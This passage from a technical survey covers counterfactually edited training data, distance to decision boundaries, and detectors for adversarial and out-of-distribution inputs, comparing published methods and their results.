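| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75% | 75% | 74% | 69% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 80% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
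| Pairs with inserted words | 68% | 79% | 66% | 55% |

Training on one kind of edit made the model better at handling that kind and worse at handling the others. When Joshi and He mixed more kinds of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose.

Training on edits worked better than training on ordinary examples only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples, probably because a larger ordinary sample covers more of the relevant features, while additional edits mostly repeat the same few types. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. With BERT, accuracy on MNLI was 60.2 per cent after training on edits and 59.7 per cent after training on ordinary examples, but with RoBERTa it was 70.0 per cent after training on edits and 73.8 per cent after training on ordinary examples. Joshi and He also confirmed the problem with negation: accuracy on the diagnostic test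 fell from 57.5 to 49.6 per cent.

This account may also explain why edits helped more with film reviews. Workers have to change many expressions of opinion to reverse a long review, but they can often edit a short sentence by changing only one or two words.

Later results fit this explanation reasonably well. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) extended the tests to sexism and hate speech, and again found better results on unfamiliar data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more varied changes to reviews. In some settings, classifiers trained on these did better than classifiers trained on people's minimal edits, including on unfamiliar data. This suggests that minimal edits, though good for locating the boundary in a test, aren't always the best training examples.

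Language models now write many of the edits used for training. *COFFEQA* describes an earlier method, DISCO, in which a large model writes the edited examples and a second model, trained for the task, filters out bad ones. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers on machine-written edits in several languages and tested them on edits written by people. On SIB200, a topic-classification dataset, the edits generally made classifiers more robust in every language. Testing on unedited text from a new source, and comparing against classifiers trained with an equal number of ordinary examples, would give stronger evidence, because human-written edits also differ from ordinary text.

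## What closeness to the boundary reveals about out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

The distance from an input to its contrastive example is an upper limit on the input's distance from the decision boundary. Closeness to the boundary could help detect some adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs without knowing the correct label, because minimal adversarial examples lie almost on the boundary and unfamiliar images are usually somewhat closer to it than ordinary ones. But it can miss others, because an attacker can move an example further past the boundary, and inputs very unlike the training data are often far from any boundary.

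### Where a minimal attack stops

An attack that searches for the smallest change to an input can stop once the label changes. DeepFool, for instance, enlarges the change that reaches the boundary by only 2 per cent. Most ordinary images are further from the boundary because they do not come from such a search.

A random step in 784 dimensions typically moves only 1/28 of its length towards a flat boundary, so an image 1 unit away needs about 28 units of random noise to change its label, while an adversarial example 0.01 units past the boundary needs only 0.28. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports the same pattern in trained classifiers, where the boundary was closest in adversarial directions, further away in directions between the classes, and furthest in random directions.

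Cao and Gong built a defence on this, called region classification, which classifies many slightly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, tested it on minimal adversarial examples, and it recovered the correct label for 95 per cent of handwritten digits and 71 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. The wrongly labelled region must usually be narrow or curved near these examples, with the original class on most sides, because if the boundary were flat, slightly more than half of the altered copies would keep the wrong label.

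### Distances in many directions

He and colleagues then measured the surroundings of each image more fully by moving away from it in small steps until the label changed, and recording the distance and the new label. For digits they did this along 784 perpendicular directions, both forwards and backwards, and for CIFAR-10 along 1,000 of the 3,072 possible. Around minimal adversarial examples, a short step in most directions led back to the original class. Around ordinary images the boundary was further away, and the neighbouring labels were more varied, especially for digits.

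An attacker who expects a test of closeness to the boundary can change the input more, so that it lies further inside the wrong region. Warren He and colleagues made such examples. For digits, the average change roughly doubled and the accuracy of region classification fell to 1 per cent. For CIFAR-10, the average change grew by 37 per cent and accuracy fell to 5 per cent. No threshold on the smallest or median distance to the boundary could separate the altered digits from ordinary ones.

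The full set of distances still contained useful information. He and colleagues trained a small network to detect adversarial examples from the sorted distances and the mix of neighbouring labels. The table gives the detector's errors on digits, for a classifier with ordinary training. "Deeper attacks" go further past the boundary.

| Detector trained on | Ordinary images flagged | Minimal attacks missed | Deeper attacks missed |
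|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal attacks | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| Deeper attacks | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |

The second detector classified at least 90.4 per cent of each kind of image correctly, but the first missed three-quarters of the attacks it had not trained on. Another new attack might defeat the second detector in the same way, a question He and colleagues leave open. False alarms would also be a problem in practice, because if one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the second detector would flag about 100 ordinary images for every adversarial one. Measuring the distances took up to 70 seconds per image.

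The fast gradient sign method often pushes inputs well past the boundary. In a small test on ImageNet photographs, a detector trained on this method's examples flagged 39 per cent of ordinary images and missed 41 per cent of adversarial ones, not much better than guessing. Hein and colleagues used an attack that takes many steps within a fixed limit, and ordinary networks classified the resulting images with an average confidence of at least 99.9 per cent. Closeness to the boundary therefore indicates an attack that stopped early, and many wrongly labelled inputs are not close to it.

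Measured distances to the boundary can be misleading. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) counts how often a randomly chosen direction reaches the boundary only at pixel values outside the permitted range, where no image exists. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that when training continued long past the best test result, many inputs far from the boundary had gradients that the computer rounded to zero, so a search that follows gradients has no direction to take from those inputs.

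### Distances between internal representations

Measuring distance in a network's last internal layer avoids some of these difficulties. The final scores are linear functions of that layer's features, so the boundaries there are flat and a program can find the closest one exactly. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) does this for a CIFAR-10 network with 64 features in its last layer. One test image was 2.494 units from the nearest boundary, and its adversarial version, which the network labelled an aeroplane, was 0.0001 units away.

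An image and its adversarial version look alike. In pixel space, ordinary images are already very close to the boundary in the directions that attacks use, so closeness there is a poor sign of an attack. In feature space, the attack's small change moved the image at least 2.494 units, from a typical position to an extremely unusual one. The adversarial version of every test image was closer to the boundary than any unaltered training or test image, so a single distance threshold could detect them all. This result covers standard attacks such as DeepFool. Yousefzadeh suggests next studying adversarial examples that stay far from the boundary in feature space.

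Some genuine images are also fairly close to a boundary. One photograph, of a bird with wires above and below it, was 0.37 units from the boundary. When Yousefzadeh removed the wires, the distance rose to 1.23. A small distance can therefore mean that an image is ambiguous to the network.

Distance from the boundary has the same weakness as ODIN's confidence score when applied to contrastive examples, because good contrastive examples also lie near the boundary. In the loan example, the applicant with 1.4 pets, the applicant with three pets and the correctly approved applicant all score 29.5, so distance can't separate them.

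### A fast detector for unfamiliar images

A classifier should be less decisive about images from classes it has never seen, which would put them closer to its boundaries. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, turned this expectation into a detector that also works on the last layer's features. For an input with features **z** and predicted label *k*, it first computes a distance for every other label *c*:

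*D*(*c*) = (*s*ₖ − *s*꜀) / ‖**w**ₖ − **w**꜀‖

Here *s*ₖ and *s*꜀ are the two labels' scores, and **w**ₖ and **w**꜀ are their weights. The formula gives the distance from **z** to the plane where the two labels tie. The true distance to label *c*'s region can be longer, because a third label may score highest at the point on the plane closest to **z**, but the formula is exact for the nearest plane. The detector averages these distances, divides the average by the distance from **z** to the mean of the training features, and flags the input if the result is below a threshold.

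The division is necessary because features far from the mean also tend to be far from the boundaries. Suppose there are three labels and two features, with the training mean at (0, 0). The predicted label's weights differ from the other two labels' weights by (3, 4) and (3, −4), both of length 5.

| | Ordinary input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (2, 0) | (6, 4) |
| Lead over the other two labels | 6 and 6 | 34 and 2 |
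| Distances to the two planes | 1.2 and 1.2 | 6.8 and 0.4 |
| Average distance | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance from the mean | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Detector's score | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Judged only by average distance, the unfamiliar input looks safer than the other. Dividing each average by the input's distance from the mean reverses the order, and a threshold of 0.55 would then separate the two. Liu and Qin prove that both effects occur in a simplified model where each class is a round cluster and the clusters are evenly spaced.

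The tests of the detector used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with four other image collections as the unfamiliar inputs for each. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images that each detector accepted when set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary ones.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 61% | 67% |
| ODIN | 43% | 56% |
| Mahalanobis | 36% | 87% |
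| Distance to nearest training examples | 34% | 54% |
| Liu and Qin's detector | 31% | 51% |

Their detector had the best averages, by small margins, but still accepted half of the unfamiliar images with the ImageNet network. With the same network, the nearest-neighbour method did better on pictures of textures, accepting 12 per cent of them compared with 38 per cent for their detector. The detector's clearest advantage is speed, as it added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds the CIFAR-10 network took per image, while the nearest-neighbour method raised the total to 1.95 milliseconds.

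Detection improved as Liu and Qin averaged the distance to the decision boundary over more labels, and was worst when they used only the nearest boundary. The closest contrastive example gives only the distance to that nearest boundary, so it is a weaker detector than the whole set of contrastive examples.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detectors and found that the best one depends on the network and on how unfamiliar the images are. On a convolutional network, Liu and Qin's detector was often among the best for moderately or very unfamiliar images, but simpler measures based on the network's scores did better for images closer to the training data. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading detectors usually measured how badly a few main directions of variation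 could reconstruct an input's features. Liu and Qin had reported a narrow lead for their detector on a vision transformer, but they compared it with fewer detectors.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that boundary-based detectors work better when each class's features form a tight cluster that lines up with the classifier's weights. They used this to choose detectors for a second convolutional network without showing it any unfamiliar images, but the method did not transfer well to other types of network. They also cite Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with different training recipes and found that no detector was best for all of them.

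### Training on outliers near the data

Researchers can include outliers in a classifier's training instead of adding a detector afterward. In this approach, "near the boundary" usually means near the edge of the data distribution, not the model's boundary between two labels. An input just outside a class, on the side facing away from all the other classes, is at the edge of the data but far from the model's boundary.

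Lee et al. (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a penalty that is zero only if the classifier gives every label the same probability on an outlier. They illustrated the value of nearby outliers with two clusters of points in a square 100 units wide. The classifier remained overconfident near the clusters when 100 outliers were scattered over the whole square, but was confident only about the clusters when all 100 were placed in a central square 40 units wide. The smaller square had about six times as many outliers per unit of area where they were most needed.

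Training on real outliers can fail in a similar way. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with pictures of house numbers as outliers detected 99.8 per cent of them, up from 13.7 per cent. But its detection of indoor and outdoor scenes from the LSUN dataset fell from 14.0 to 10.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a generator to produce outliers that resemble the data but that the classifier classifies with low confidence. Training with these outliers raised detection of the LSUN scenes from 14.0 to 39.1 per cent.

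In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) found that the generator covered only parts of the edge, even in two dimensions. It had done better in Lee and colleagues' own demonstration, but there the classifier guiding it had already trained on suitable outliers. Vernekar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained with outliers all around the edge could still be highly confident further out. Adding a separate "reject" label for the outliers fixed this in their experiments, although they could not guarantee that it always would. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) describes another generator, whose outliers formed a closed ring around a simple set of data.

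Pei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, generate outliers as features instead of images. They start with easy outliers, drawn evenly from the range of the features, and add harder ones by pushing realistic features towards the edge of the data. A second network learns to tell real features from both kinds of outlier. They multiply this network's estimate of how likely an input is to be familiar by the classifier's confidence, so an unfamiliar input scores low even if the classifier is confident of its label.

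Large collections of real images offer more variety than a generator, but most of the images are too easy to distinguish from the training data for the classifier to learn much from them. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) uses the difficult images more often. Its method, Hopfield Boosting, compares the features of each of these outlier images with those of ordinary images and other outliers. Under a simple model of the two groups, this gives a probability *p* that the outlier is an ordinary image, and the method selects the outlier for training in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). An outlier with *p* = 0.5 therefore appears about 25 times as often as one with *p* = 0.01. The network trains to separate the selected outliers from ordinary images, and the method then updates the probabilities.

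Hopfield Boosting accepted 0.92 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar for CIFAR-10 and 36.60 per cent for ImageNet, compared with 2.28 and 50.74 per cent for the best earlier method that trained on outliers. These figures do not isolate the benefit of choosing outliers near the decision boundary, because Hofmann and colleagues also changed the training objective, and some earlier methods already favoured such outliers.

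### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues' theorem on ReLU networks explains why training at the edge of the data may not be enough. A linear score is the simplest example. Multiplying the input (1, 1) by a growing number *k* makes the earlier score, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 10, equal to 7*k* − 10. The distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by 5. The last column gives the probability obtained by applying the logistic function to the score.

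| *k* | Score | Distance to the boundary | Confidence in the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.6 | 95.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 18 | 3.6 | over 99.9999% |
| 100 | 690 | 138 | almost exactly 100% |

If all real inputs were within 5 units of the origin, the last input would be far outside the data, yet the classifier would be more certain about it than about any real input. The score stays constant only in directions parallel to the boundary. Multiples of (4, −3), for example, always score −10. A ReLU network almost always behaves the same way once the path enters its last linear region.

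Dividing by the distance from the mean, as Liu and Qin do, does not fully solve this. In the three-label example, multiplying the ordinary input's features by ten gives (20, 0). Its average distance to the planes is 12 and its distance from the mean is 20, so its score is 0.60, the same as the ordinary input's.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9 per cent confident in its classification. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a digit network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. The resulting images had pixel values beyond the permitted range, which is where the theorem applies. But when the researchers brought the values back within it, ordinary networks were still over 95 per cent confident about at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

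They also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise images. In a stronger version, they did the same for whichever image near each noise image got the highest confidence. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. With ten labels, the lowest possible average is 10 per cent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst nearby noise |
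|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on noise helped with images very different from the photographs, but not with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Training on nearby outliers has the opposite weakness, as Vernekar and colleagues found, so the two methods complement each other. Neither removes the underlying problem. Even after the strongest training, which raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, enlarging the noise eventually produced 99.9 per cent confidence.

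Some other classifiers do not have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes less to the scores the farther it is from the input. Hein and colleagues prove that such a network gives every label nearly the same probability when the input is far from all the training examples.

The theorem still applies to a classifier with a reject label. One label still wins far from the data, but if training goes well, that label is "reject".

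### Which unfamiliar inputs a contrastive example can represent

A search for contrastive examples would miss some out-of-distribution regions around Vernekar and colleagues' test data. The two classes are round clusters with a standard deviation of 1, centred on (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and a classifier can separate them with a vertical line halfway between. The closest contrastive example to any training point is then directly across, just past that line. These examples are about ten standard deviations from both centres, so they are clearly out-of-distribution, but they all fall in a short strip between the clusters. None is near (14, 0), just beyond the right-hand cluster, or near (50, 0), where a linear classifier would be more confident than it is about the data. Using these examples as training outliers would therefore leave the outer sides of both clusters uncovered.

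Contrastive examples can represent unfamiliar inputs that lie between classes, such as a blend of a 3 and a 5, and inputs just off the data in a direction where the boundary is close, such as off-axis points near a tilted boundary. They cannot represent an input from a new class that the network places deep inside a known class, or an input far out on the side of a class opposite the other classes.

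Starting the search from the unfamiliar input doesn't help. For the applicant with a salary of €28,000 and five million pets, the closest contrastive example at the same salary has two pets, so the search would have to remove 4,999,998 pets to reach it. Comparing the application with past ones would show much more directly that it is strange.
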